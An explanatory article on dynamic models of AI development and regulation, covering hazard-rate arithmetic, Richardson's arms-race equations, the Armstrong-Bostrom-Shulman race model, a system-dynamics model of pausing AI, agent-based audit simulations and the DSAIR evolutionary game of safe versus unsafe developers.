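# Dynamic models of AI development and regulation: what they can and cannot say about regulation, disaster avoidance and societal benefit

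## What dynamic models of AI regulation are and why people build them

A dynamic model is a set of rules for computing how a system changes over time. Weather forecasters and epidemiologists have used such models for decades. In a dynamic model of AI development, the system consists of the companies or countries that build AI. The rules describe how fast they work, how much care they take, how danger grows, how safety knowledge accumulates, and how a law or an agreement alters all of this. People usually build these models to compare how the same race between developers turns out with and without a fine, an inspection regime or a limit on development speed, both in the chance of disaster and in the benefits people get from the technology.

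Regulators had new reason to want such comparisons in the autumn of 2026. In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to support work on tools for doing this. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead (Fudenberg and Koh 2026, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*). Later that month six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits. The accord doesn't limit the speed of development, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) concludes from a model of competing companies that it will not slow them down. All these people are making claims about how developers will respond over months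 and years to a rule or its absence, and a dynamic model is a way to work through such claims.

### The parts of a model

A state variable is a quantity that the model tracks over time. Gan tracks computing power, the capability of the most advanced AI, and the stock of safety knowledge. A parameter is a number that the modeller fixes before the run, such as Gan's six-month doubling time for computing power. A structural assumption is a choice about which quantities exist and how they affect each other. For example, Gan assumes that safety knowledge, once gained, reduces the danger at every later level of capability. Simulation means applying the model's rules to actual numbers, step by step, usually on a computer.

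A simulation small enough to do by hand illustrates how these parts fit together, though its numbers don't describe any real company. Capability starts at 1 and grows by 5% a month. Safety capacity, the highest capability that existing safety methods can handle, starts at 1.5 and increases by 0.05 a month.

| Month | Capability | Safety capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 1.34 | 1.80 |
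| 12 | 1.80 | 2.10 |
| 17 | 2.29 | 2.35 |
| 18 | 2.41 | 2.40 |

In the first month, capability and safety capacity both gain 0.05, so the gap between them stays the same. But capability gains a percentage of a growing total each month, while safety capacity gains a fixed amount, so capability overtakes in month 18. If capability grew by 6% a month, it would overtake four months earlier, in month 14, and if it grew by 4%, nine months later, in month 27.

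Those runs differ only in a parameter, but changing the model's structure can matter just as much. Suppose safety capacity also compounds, at about 3.3% a month, so that it still gains 0.05 in the first month. Capability then overtakes it in month 26 instead of month 18, though an observer with one month of data could not tell the two versions apart. If safety capacity instead grows by 5% a month, perhaps because better AI speeds up safety research as much as everything else, capability never overtakes it.

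All of these versions also assume that capability and safety capacity lie on a common scale, so that one can subtract the first from the second. No such agreed scale exists. Fudenberg and Koh make the same assumption in a much richer model, where danger begins once the most capable AI passes a moving safety threshold.

### From hazard to probability

Overtaking is not yet a disaster. To turn a dangerous situation into a probability, modellers use a hazard rate: the rate at which a disaster occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. Gan gives the example of a hazard of 1% a month that lasts for a year. Added up over the twelve months it makes a cumulative hazard, H, of 0.12. The probability of disaster is

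P = 1 − e^(−H),

where e is the constant 2.718…, and with H = 0.12 this comes to about 11%. The result is a little below 12% because a first disaster can strike only if none has struck before, and with each month that becomes slightly less likely. At low hazards the correction hardly matters. At high ones it does: a hazard of 10% a month for a year gives H = 1.2 and a probability of 70%, where plain addition would give an impossible 120%.

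The formula also matters for reading policy claims, because "halves the risk" could mean halving the cumulative hazard or halving the probability of catastrophe. In Gan's main scenario the cumulative hazard is about 1.39, which corresponds to a 75% probability of catastrophe. Halving that hazard would lower the probability only to 50%, so a rule would have to cut the hazard by considerably more than half to halve the probability.

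Danger depends in turn on developers' choices, so many modellers look for an equilibrium, a set of choices where no participant would gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. For example, two companies that skip safety tests may both prefer that both run them, but neither may want to be the only one that does.

### Where the models come from

The oldest ancestor is a pair of equations by Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who began to write down the causes of war in mathematical form while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives them as

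dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the arms of two hostile countries, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which those arms grow. Each country arms in response to the other (k and l), slows down because of the burden of the arms it already has (a and b, which Richardson called fatigue), and adds a constant amount out of grievance (g and h). If ab is greater than kl, fatigue outweighs reaction and the two stocks level off. If kl is greater, they grow without limit. Richardson said that the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think", and the countries in them act out of habit, without pursuing a goal.

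In the patent-race models that economists built around 1980, which Fudenberg and Koh survey, firms reason about how much to invest in being first with an invention. In the earliest models, each firm makes a single investment choice. In later ones, firms can watch each other's progress and respond, so a firm that falls behind may give up or overtake the leader. These models don't include a danger that research creates for all the firms at once.

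*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman that was published in *AI and Society* in 2016, models that danger. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins the race, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity.

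Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s times e to it. On the other side of the ledger, it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance at

s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if that expression is above 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams settle on a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%.

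At the same values, two teams that learn their own capabilities, or everyone's, face a 67% chance of disaster, compared with 50% if they learn neither. Armstrong and colleagues found that disaster was always least likely when teams had no such information. They also found that extra teams usually add danger, but make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability counts for much more than corner-cutting. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

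The finding about information depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so that a weaker state sometimes wins. Public knowledge of capabilities is then less risky than private knowledge, except where a small lead almost guarantees victory. When capabilities are public, rivals who learn that they are far apart ease off, while those who learn that they are close drop their precautions. Luck strengthens the first effect relative to the second. In these models, whether a government should want AI developers to disclose their progress therefore depends on how much luck there is in research.

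The race model of Armstrong and colleagues also leaves out time. Every team chooses once, and the analysis goes straight to the equilibrium, a simplification they acknowledge in a footnote. This is a serious gap for regulators, who cannot use a model without time to compare an early rule with a late one, or a short pause with a long one.

### The case for modelling

Advocates of dynamic models first point to the shortage of data. In *To regulate or not*, an early presentation of what is now called the DSAIR model, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) argue that nobody has easy access to data on the AI race, so researchers have to rely on theory instead. The situation had not improved much by 2026, when Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, still found few attempts to quantify what the many proposals for AI regulation would achieve.

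Regulators deciding whether to wait for better data face the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge set out in 1980. The effects of a technology are hard to predict until people have developed it extensively and use it widely, but by then it is so entrenched that it is difficult to control. Han and colleagues give the first half of the dilemma as their reason to build models. If observation will come too late, researchers can at least work out which outcomes are possible under which conditions.

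In *Why Model?*, Epstein (2008) argues more generally that anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war would unfold is already running a model, but an implicit one, whose assumptions are hidden and whose consistency is untested. For example, the familiar warning that if one country slows its AI companies down, a rival will overtake them rests on assumptions about how far behind the rival is, whether the rival would also slow down if it could, and how much danger both would face at full speed. Writing the warning as a model lets a reader dispute these assumptions one at a time. Fudenberg and Koh modeled it for two firms and found that it holds when the risk of disaster is low and fails when the risk is high.

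The argument for these models that is closest to policy starts from the risk that too little regulation lets developers cut corners, while too much stifles useful work. Han (2022) argues in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* that finding a balance requires first knowing how competition works and how rules change it, "a task well-suited for dynamic systems or agent-based models". (An agent-based model simulates many individual decision-makers, whose choices together produce the overall pattern.) Members of the same research group made the case to a general audience in The Conversation. In their simulations, developers who ignored safety always won the short races, or "sprints", but did not always win the "marathons", and regulating the marathons held back their benefits. They concluded that applying one rule to every AI race would serve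 some races badly. This finding is useful, but regulators would still have to tell sprints from marathons in advance, which is hard.

### The case against

One objection is that a model without data may only be its author's assumptions in numerical form. Someone who believes that competition is ruinous will build that belief into the model, choose parameters to match, and report that regulation is urgent. A sceptic can reach the opposite conclusion in the same way. The equations then add only an appearance of precision, which is harmful if it persuades a minister.

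Richardson's equations show that this worry is reasonable and that data do not automatically resolve it. Richardson compared the equations with the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914 and took its exponential growth as support. But as Smith points out, spending would also grow exponentially if each country's arms industry drove it from within and neither side reacted to the other. The equations were also so loosely specified that a researcher could try different measures of arms and different forms of equation until some combination confirmed what the researcher already believed. A century of work has produced only limited evidence of stable equations of Richardson's type. In the best case, India and Pakistan from 1962 to 1997, the relationship seems to have broken down at about the time both countries became nuclear powers.

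Models of AI have much less evidence behind them, and their builders often admit it. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) model an arms race with the capabilities of attackers and defenders as state variables. They call all their numbers illustrative and leave calibration as the central open problem. Gan states that the baseline numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. Gan chose one of them, the strength of competition, so that racing companies would put half of their computing power into research, so nobody can cite the model as evidence that companies race that hard.

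This objection is weaker than it seems, because the consequences of an assumption can surprise even the person who made it. Gan found, for instance, that if the most dangerous stretch of development takes less than about 13 months at full speed, no strength of competition reproduces the assumed share of one half. Gan did not build that result into the model. Epstein adds that models have many uses besides prediction. Plate tectonics, for example, explains earthquakes without predicting when the next one will come. On this view, an uncalibrated race model can support a conditional claim such as "if luck matters little, disclosure is dangerous", and readers can then argue about whether luck does matter little. The model can't support a numerical estimate such as "disclosure raises the risk by 17 points".

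It is harder to deal with quantities that every model in a field leaves out. Modellers can vary their parameters to see which conclusions change (sensitivity analysis), but this cannot reveal a missing quantity. Han, Leibo and colleagues note that existing race models leave out users whose trust affects how quickly AI spreads, markets in which several winners coexist, and developers who cooperate on safety testing. A model without users cannot help a regulator assess a policy that works through users' trust.

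## Choosing the question and mapping the feedback loops

No model can include every quantity that might matter, so modellers usually start from a question and include only what bears on it. Paz (2025) argues in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* that regulators start from the wrong question when they ask how risky an AI system is and attach duties to each class of risk, as the EU's AI Act does. Paz would have them ask how a rule changes the behaviour of everyone it affects, since firms reorganise their products and decisions to stay outside a regulated class. Dynamic models suit questions about changed behaviour, provided the question is stated precisely enough to compute an answer.

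### From a worry to a question

A model can address the worry that AI companies are moving too fast only after someone turns it into a specific question. That requires choosing a quantity, a period, a rule, and an alternative to compare the rule with, and any of these choices can decide the answer. For example, the question might be how much a compulsory outside safety test before each release would change the probability of a disaster over the next ten years, compared with current law.

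The apparent effect of a rule can depend heavily on which quantity is measured. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulates 80 firms in an unspecified industry as they learn by trial and error how close to a legal limit they can profitably operate, first under a vague rule and then under one precise enough for a computer to check. The share of firms just inside the limit rises from 28% to 40% in the regulator's readings, but only from 37% to 41% in the firms' actual behaviour. A regulator who tracked the readings would greatly overestimate how far the precise rule had changed behaviour.

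The period a model covers matters because the harms and benefits of regulation arrive at different times. If capability overtakes safety methods in month 18, a model that covers only one year will show no danger under any rule. A model that stops when a two-year pause ends will count all the benefits people went without, but few of the safety gains.

A rule enters a model only as a change to some number. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market where the regulator can audit an AI company. An audit directly cuts the company's research efficiency by 15% for three months, and in the rule-based version a company that has attracted the regulator's attention also moves a few per cent of its budget to safety. The audit cannot block a release. With audits modelled this way, the simulation cannot show whether real audits catch dangerous flaws.

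Modellers often use the absence of all regulation as their baseline. *Beyond Private or Public* (2025), for example, compares laissez-faire with subsidies for open-source AI, a tax, a cap on market share and a package of measures, running each scenario 100 times. The comparison is clean, but few governments start with no regulation. He's results show that the choice of baseline can change whether a policy appears to help. When the regulator combines the precise rule with partly random audits and an extra trigger for intervention when harm appears, He's index of consumer harm falls from 0.202 to 0.177. That is still slightly above the 0.175 under the old vague rule.

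### Five kinds of model

Once the question is clear, the modeller has to pick a kind of model. Five kinds dominate work on AI development and regulation.

| Kind | What it takes as given | What it explains | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock-and-flow model | How each total responds to the others, including how people and governments react | Whether growth runs away, levels off or swings, and what delays do | Starting levels, rates, delays |
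| Evolutionary game | The payoff of each behaviour against each other behaviour, and a rule for copying success | Which behaviour spreads among developers | Payoffs, number of developers, strength of copying |
| Strategic game in continuous time | Who the players are, what they want and what they can observe | When a developer would choose to speed up or slow down | Players' aims and beliefs about risk, and a structure simple enough to solve |
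| Economic growth model | How technology raises output, and how people value income, safety and the future | How much risk faster growth is worth | Growth rates, a discount rate, a value for survival |
| Agent-based simulation | A decision rule for each individual actor | Patterns that arise when many unlike actors interact | Evidence or assumptions about every type of actor, and many runs |

Someone judging a model should look first at its assumptions, because running the model cannot reveal anything new about them. For example, if companies would respond to a domestic limit on the speed of AI development by moving their research abroad, a stock-and-flow model will show this only if its builder included that link. A strategic game such as Fudenberg and Koh's can derive a company's reaction from its aims, but the mathematics restricts it to a few players and very simple politics. In the evolutionary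 race models of Han and colleagues, developers copy more successful strategies, so these models leave out companies that anticipate a rule and prepare for it.

Dave and colleagues chose agent-based simulation because six companies, many benchmarks and dozens of rounds made the game too complex to solve exactly. They also reasoned that stock-and-flow models work with totals and so cannot represent differences between companies. That is slightly overstated, since Richardson gave each of two countries its own stock of arms, and a modeller could do the same for six companies. But adding 51 groups of customers would make the diagram unreadable.

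### Loops, stocks and flows

Brookings' *AI is changing the physics of collective intelligence* points out that stock-and-flow modelling, also known as system dynamics, is already routine in research on climate, financial stability and pandemics. Modellers usually begin by drawing feedback loops, which are chains of effects that return to their start and either reinforce or balance the original change.

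*Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety* (Reddy, 2026) maps three feedback loops. In the "Build Race", insecurity about foreign rivals leads a state to support its AI industry, which raises capability and makes every state feel less secure. In the "Sinking Floor", the same insecurity makes states refuse binding commitments, so international agreements lose credibility and offer less reassurance. Both loops are reinforcing. The only balancing loop is the "Lagging Brake", in which people see the damage AI does and press their governments to regulate it. This loop acts late because harms surface slowly, and lobbying weakens it.

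This diagram is plausible, and someone who disagrees can point to the arrow they think is wrong. But it has no numbers, so it can't show whether the brake stops the race or only slows it a little. To find out, a modeller has to turn the diagram into stocks, which are quantities that build up or run down like water in a bath, and flows, which are the rates at which stocks change.

### The AI Safety Camp model

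AI Safety Camp, a three-month online programme in which teams work on chosen projects, attempted this conversion in early 2026. Its call for participants, *AI Safety Camp 11*, set the task of mapping routes to an international treaty pausing AI development, to help the campaign group PauseAI and its allies. The brief did not assume that such a treaty was the best policy. Will Petillo, lwen2027 and colleagues described the finished model in a June 2026 forum post, *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*.

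The team built the model around the question of how a pause could come about, a question useful to campaigners deciding where to focus their efforts. A minister deciding whether a pause is worthwhile needs to know what it would achieve and what its downsides would be, but none of the model's four core loops tracks what people gain from AI.

The model has three layers. The bottom layer, Reality, contains the technical and market forces that drive AI development. These feed into Perception, which covers the harms people already suffer and those they expect. Perception feeds into Response, where industry influence, activism and public concern shape domestic and international regulation. Response then feeds back into Reality, since regulation restrains development.

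Four core loops run through these layers:

- Capability feeds on itself, because better AI makes better research tools and attracts investment.
- Safety research also benefits from better tools and from having more advanced models to study, but it has to keep up with the capabilities it is meant to control.
- Advancing capability causes a loss of control and pushes costs onto society. Public grievance grows, and regulation limits further advances.
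- Activists speed up the conversion of harm into regulation, and companies with money at stake obstruct it.

The team first built detailed subsystems that it couldn't connect. It made progress only after writing plain-English stories about cause and effect, checking them against published research, and drawing diagrams from the ones that held up. The team added an element only if that element helped complete a feedback loop from one of those stories, and each story had to concern regulation that limits capability. It modelled an element in more detail only if the element mattered to the behaviour of the whole model, its output conflicted with known patterns, and fixing the conflict required new inputs. These rules are a sensible way to stop a diagram from growing too large, but they also exclude most policies that make AI safer without limiting it, which again follows from the question.

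The team put every quantity on a scale from 0 to 1 to keep the arithmetic manageable. A capability of 1 means full artificial general intelligence. Many of the model's assumptions break down at that point, so the model covers only the approach to it. Such scales make it easy to connect unlike things, such as capability and public grievance, but nobody can look up their values. No instrument measures public grievance from 0 to 1, and there is no reason to think that a move from 0.4 to 0.5 is as large as one from 0.8 to 0.9.

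Continuous scales also could not represent single events. The incidents that anger the public are mostly major news stories that come at unpredictable times, but the team replaced them with an "incident rate", roughly the average level of incidents at any moment. This simplification affects one of the team's main findings.

### Capacity and limiter

Petillo and colleagues also built a much smaller model, of a self-reinforcing process and something that restrains it. They give its rule in words. The equations below are a reconstruction that reproduces the behaviour they report:

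dC/dt = a(C − L)

dL/dt = k(C − L)

C is capacity, for example AI capability, and L is the limiter, for example regulation. Capacity grows at a times the gap between them, and the limiter grows at k times the same gap. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the gap itself changes at the rate a − k. If k is smaller than a, the gap widens exponentially and takes capacity with it. If the two are equal, the gap never changes and capacity grows in a straight line. If k is larger, the gap closes and capacity levels off at

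C₀ + a(C₀ − L₀)/(k − a),

where C₀ and L₀ are the starting values. The table uses a capacity of 2, a limiter of 1 and a = 0.5 per year. Its last column adds a delay to the reconstruction: the limiter stays at 1 for two years before it begins to respond.

| k | Final capacity if the limiter responds at once | Final capacity if it responds two years late |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6.4 |
| 0.6 | 7 | 17.3 |
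| 0.55 | 12 | 30.9 |
| 0.5 or less | never levels off | never levels off |

Petillo and colleagues correctly conclude that only the ratio of k to a affects the shape of the curve, and that everything else just stretches or shrinks the graph. But those other factors still matter to a regulator. If AI becomes dangerous at a capacity of 5, a strong limiter (k = 1) that responds at once keeps it below that level, while the same limiter responding two years late does not, even though both curves have the same shape.

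The table also shows how fragile forecasts are when the two rates are close. With k at 0.6, 0.55 and 0.5, capacity after the first year is 2.48, 2.49 and 2.50. A year of data could not distinguish these three cases, yet capacity stops growing at 7 in the first and at 12 in the second, and never stops growing in the third.

### The charge of false certainty

Critics of system dynamics have long objected that putting precise numbers on poorly understood ideas makes them look settled. Petillo and colleagues reply that this confuses being specific with being confident. In their experience, unexamined assumptions became "visible and uncomfortable" once they had to be exact enough to calculate with, and the team identified more things it didn't know as the model developed. They regard the diagram as the main product and the simulated curves mostly as a consistency check.

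This is a good answer for the builders, but readers see a finished model with a few adjustable settings and a line graph. Much of its logic is in code behind the diagram, and readers haven't been through the months of discomfort that taught the team to distrust the model's numbers.

When the model produced an implausible outcome, the team reconsidered the logic behind it. This catches mistakes, but it also tends to remove surprises that might have changed the team's minds, so agreement between the model's curves and the team's expectations is weak evidence that either is right.

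The standard remedy is sensitivity analysis. Petillo and colleagues say they did not do one because they lacked time and suitable tools, and that results which depend on precise settings would be a sign of error. Sensitivity analysis is feasible for models of this type. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* drew its uncertain parameters at random over many runs and reported which of them could reverse the outcome.

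### What the findings on delay and incidents rest on

The team's main finding is that the path from an advance in AI to a new rule has many steps, and each step takes time and weakens the pressure for action. Anything that shortens the path could therefore matter a great deal, even a modest transparency law that helps the government respond faster to the next incident. Amplifying the response matters even more, for example through politicians who act before voters demand it.

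The capacity-and-limiter equations support this ranking. If the limiter is too weak, removing the delay has no lasting effect, because capacity never levels off. If the limiter is strong enough, the delay determines how high capacity gets. But the equations cannot show which case describes real governments, and the team has no measurement of either rate.

The claim that incident response and transparency are among the most powerful levers is less well supported. To rank levers, a modeller has to vary each one in turn and compare the results, which the team left for later. The claim rests on the diagram, especially the belief that visible incidents can overcome the influence of lobbying and voluntary pledges. That belief may well be right, but it is an assumption the team built into the model, so a legislator should treat it as an informed argument.

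Using an incident rate adds to the problem, because a model without individual incidents is poorly suited to studying how fast governments respond to them. *Stability of AI Governance Systems* (2026) offers one alternative, in which controversy affects public trust and the level of trust affects how intense later controversy becomes. A single scandal disturbs this system, but whether the system recovers depends on its fixed parameters. If politics works this way, one shocking incident will not produce lasting regulation unless something else changes too.

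### Simulating the actors one by one

Agent-based simulation goes further by modelling incidents at individual companies. Dave and colleagues simulate six AI companies over 40 months, along with a regulator, a news outlet, an organisation that publishes benchmark scores, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers. Each month, every company has a 20% base chance of an incident, which the simulation adjusts for the company's safety spending, market share and record. Half of all incidents are minor and 7% are critical.

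At the base rate, the six companies together have about one critical incident a year (6 × 12 × 0.20 × 0.07 ≈ 1). A stock-and-flow model would spread that incident evenly over the twelve months. Random draws give no critical incident in 36% of years, and three or more in 8%. This matters when people respond to a threshold, as the regulator in this simulation does, because a whole incident in one month can cross a threshold that a twelfth of an incident every month would not reach.

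In one run, the leading company gained market share for 25 months and then lost 36 percentage points in a single month after a critical incident. The regulator ordered an audit five months later. Delay, loss of trust and partial recovery all appear here as a sequence of events at one company, which the AI Safety Camp model cannot produce. It is only one run, however, and another set of random draws would tell another story. That is why Dave and colleagues used 50 rule-based runs per condition for their main results, which concern whether keeping benchmark questions private brings scores closer to what users experience. (It does on most benchmarks and has the opposite effect on a few.)

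The extra detail requires extra assumptions. Dave and colleagues grade theirs as calibrated (fitted to data), anchored (supported in outline by data or literature) or stipulated (chosen for a stated reason, without direct evidence). Of the twelve assumptions they list behind their main result, they rate only the three-month lag in reporting private scores as calibrated. The incident rate and the mix of severities are stipulated. The simulation therefore represents the effects of an incident better than a smooth rate does, but there is no better evidence behind its estimate of how often incidents happen. The grading is worth copying because readers can see immediately which assumptions to question.

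A model's detailed rules can also produce a result by accident. In an early version of He's simulation, firms set their conduct relative to the legal limit, and reducing the noise in the regulator's readings could make firms appear to cluster at the limit even if their conduct had barely changed. He rebuilt the model to separate firms' actual conduct from the regulator's reading of it. Readers could not have spotted the error from the first version's graphs alone.

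Some modellers now let language models make the decisions, as Dave and colleagues did in part of their work. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested such agents in a simulated AI race and found that they could recite the rules well but failed to track the state of the game or calculate expected payoffs. Giving them the correct arithmetic could change what they did next. An agent that slows down in such a race may have misjudged the game, so a modeller has to check that it understands the game before interpreting its choices as caution.

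## Modelling developers who copy whatever pays: the choice between safe and unsafe development

The race in which those language models lost track of the game is a version of the DSAIR ("domain supremacy through AI race") model, which Han and colleagues published in full in 2020. A domain is one field of application, such as digital marketing or military hardware. The Conversation's *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough* describes hundreds of such races with different goals.

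The DSAIR model comes from evolutionary game theory, which John Maynard Smith and George Price began in 1973 with a mathematical treatment of contests between animals. Evolutionary game theory studies which behaviours spread through a population whose members copy whatever succeeds, whereas classical game theory studies what a reasoning player would choose. As Han explains, success depends on what everyone else is doing, so a behaviour can do well while it is rare and badly once it is common. In the DSAIR model, unsafe development spreads when careless developers get ahead and others copy them, without any developer deciding that safety is a waste of money.

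### The race and its payoffs

Two developers race to dominate a domain by completing W development steps. In every round, each works either safely or unsafely. Working safely costs c and advances a developer one step, while working unsafely costs nothing and advances it s steps. The two share the round's market revenue b in proportion to their speed. Whoever finishes first takes the prize B, and they split it if they finish together.

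| Symbol | Meaning | Usual value |
|---|---|---|
| W | Steps to dominance | 100 (short race) or 1,000,000 (long race) |
| b | Revenue the developers share in each round | 4 |
| B | Prize for finishing first | 10,000 |
| c | Cost of working safely for one round | 1 |
| s | Speed advantage of unsafe work | 1.5 |
| p_r | Disaster probability for a developer who is always unsafe | 0 to 1 |
| p_fo | Chance per round that unsafe work comes to light | 0 to 1 |

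An unsafe developer risks detection and disaster. If it is detected, it earns nothing in that round, and a safe rival gets all of b. A disaster is much worse, because the developer loses everything it gained in the whole race. The probability of disaster is proportional to the share of rounds in which the developer was unsafe, so a developer that was unsafe in half the rounds faces a probability of p_r/2.

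The payoffs for a single round are:

- safe against safe: b/2 − c
- safe against unsafe: (1 − p_fo)·b/(s + 1) + p_fo·b − c
- unsafe against safe: (1 − p_fo)·sb/(s + 1)
- unsafe against unsafe: (1 − p_fo²)·b/2

With the usual values and no detection, these payoffs are 1, 0.6, 2.4 and 2, so in any single round unsafe development gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does.

Han and colleagues allow three strategies. Two are unconditional: always safe and always unsafe. The third, conditionally safe, starts safe and then copies the rival's previous move. (A 2026 laboratory experiment, which Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, ran with human players, led them to add a strategy that starts unsafe and then copies.)

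To compare whole races, Han and colleagues average each developer's earnings per round. Two safe developers need W rounds and split the prize, so each gets B/2W per round. An unsafe developer racing a safe one finishes in W/s rounds and keeps the whole prize, which makes sB/W per round. Two unsafe developers get sB/2W each. Adding the revenue from each round, and multiplying the unsafe totals by the chance of avoiding disaster, 1 − p_r, gives the full payoffs. For a short race with p_r = 0.6 and no detection they are:

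| Payoff per round to | Against always safe | Against always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 51.0 | 0.6 |
| Always unsafe | 61.0 | 30.8 |

Each developer earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does, yet two unsafe developers earn 30.8 each, while two safe ones would earn 51 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In many repeated games, a player can avoid this outcome by copying the rival's last move. Here, however, the conditionally safe developer falls behind an unsafe rival in the first round and never catches up, so it misses the prize, like the always-safe developer.

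### From payoffs to behaviour

The model places these strategies in a population of Z developers, usually 100, in which everyone races everyone else. From time to time a developer A compares its average payoff, f_A, with the payoff f_B of another developer, B, and adopts B's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))).

This is the Fermi rule, which Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006) adopted from statistical physics in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*. The parameter β sets how strongly success affects copying. At β = 0, the developer copies with probability one half, regardless of payoffs. At a very high β, it nearly always copies a better performer and almost never copies a worse one.

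Suppose all 100 developers in the short race above are safe, and then one turns unsafe. It earns 61.0, while the others average 50.5. With β = 0.1, a safe developer that compares itself with the unsafe one copies it 74% of the time.

Copying alone can never bring back a strategy that has died out, so the model also lets a developer occasionally try a strategy at random. Biologists call this a mutation. Han and colleagues assume that mutations are so rare that each new strategy has either died out or taken over completely before the next one appears. The chance that it takes over is its fixation probability,

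ρ = 1 / (1 + Σᵢ e^(−β·D(i))), with i running from 1 to Z − 1,

where D(i) is the newcomers' payoff lead over the others, added up from the moment when one developer uses the new strategy to the moment when i do. In the example, a single unsafe developer takes over a safe population with a probability of 65%. A single safe developer takes over an unsafe population with a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁸.

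The last step is to treat each uniform population (all safe, all unsafe, all conditionally safe) as a state and use the fixation probabilities to calculate how likely the population is to move from one state to another. These transition probabilities determine the share of time the population spends in each state in the long run. In the example, it spends almost all its time in the unsafe state. Even a β of 0.1 makes developers almost certain to copy a strategy with a higher payoff, because the payoffs are in the tens.

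### The two boundaries in a short race

In this model, a race is short when B/W is far larger than b. Equivalently, the prize B is far larger than Wb, the total the market pays out before the race ends. With the usual values, the prize is 10,000 and that total is about 400. A race that takes fifteen years can therefore count as short if the prize is big enough.

In such a race one can drop the revenue and safety costs from the payoffs and keep only the prize. A group of safe developers then does better than a group of unsafe ones when

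B/2W > (1 − p_r)·sB/2W,

which simplifies to

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

To find out which behaviour copying selects, one asks which takeover is more likely, safe replacing unsafe or the reverse. In a large population, the strategy with the higher sum of payoffs against both strategies wins this comparison, and game theorists call it risk-dominant. A safe developer gets B/2W against a safe rival and no prize against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets twice as much for the whole prize as for half of it, so its sum contains three halves where the safe developer's contains one:

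B/2W > (1 − p_r)·(sB/W + sB/2W) = (1 − p_r)·3sB/2W,

or

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

With s = 1.5, the first boundary lies at 0.33 and the second at 0.78. Dropping the small terms has little effect on these values, since the complete payoffs for W = 100, without detection, give boundaries of 0.338 and 0.775.

| Disaster probability at s = 1.5 | Zone | Better for the developers as a group | What copying selects |
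|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.78 | Compliance | Safe | Safe |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | Dilemma | Safe | Unsafe |
| Below 0.33 | Innovation | Unsafe | Unsafe |

Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator should restrict unsafe development only in the dilemma zone. In the compliance zone developers already choose safe development, and in the innovation zone enforcing safety would eliminate the largest payoffs in the model.

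The dilemma zone is 2/(3s) wide, so it shrinks as the speed advantage grows. At s = 3 it runs only from 0.67 to 0.89. It shrinks because a larger speed advantage makes unsafe development beneficial at higher risks, for the group as well as for the individual, and not because fast developers behave better. The innovation zone therefore covers much of what was the dilemma zone.

Detecting unsafe development hardly matters in a short race, because a developer that is caught loses only one round's revenue, at most 4, while the prize for winning is worth 150 a round.

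### When the finish is far away

In a long race the prize, averaged over a million rounds, is worth about a hundredth of a unit per round, and developers live on b. Speed then drops out of the comparison between groups, and detection takes its place. The group does better with everyone safe when

p_r > 1 − (b − 2c) / (b(1 − p_fo²)).

For the conditionally safe strategy to be risk-dominant over always unsafe, p_r has to exceed only half of that value. The threshold for the always-safe strategy comes from the same adding-up of payoffs as before. With the usual values:

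| Disaster probability above which | No detection | Detection probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The group does better with everyone safe | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Copying favours conditionally safe over always unsafe | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Copying favours always safe over always unsafe | 0.64 | any value |

The dilemma is now reversed. With a disaster probability of 0.2 and a detection probability of 0.5, developers would earn about 1.2 a round if all were unsafe and 1 if all were safe, but a population that chooses between these two strategies spends 96% of its time in the safe state. Unsafe developers lose too much revenue when they are exposed, and that revenue goes to their safe rivals. Han and colleagues conclude that in this zone regulators should encourage risk-taking and monitor less. More monitoring would also end the conflict by making everyone safe, but at a lower payoff. If an exposed company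 loses its revenue for a large share of the remaining race, the effect is the same as certain detection.

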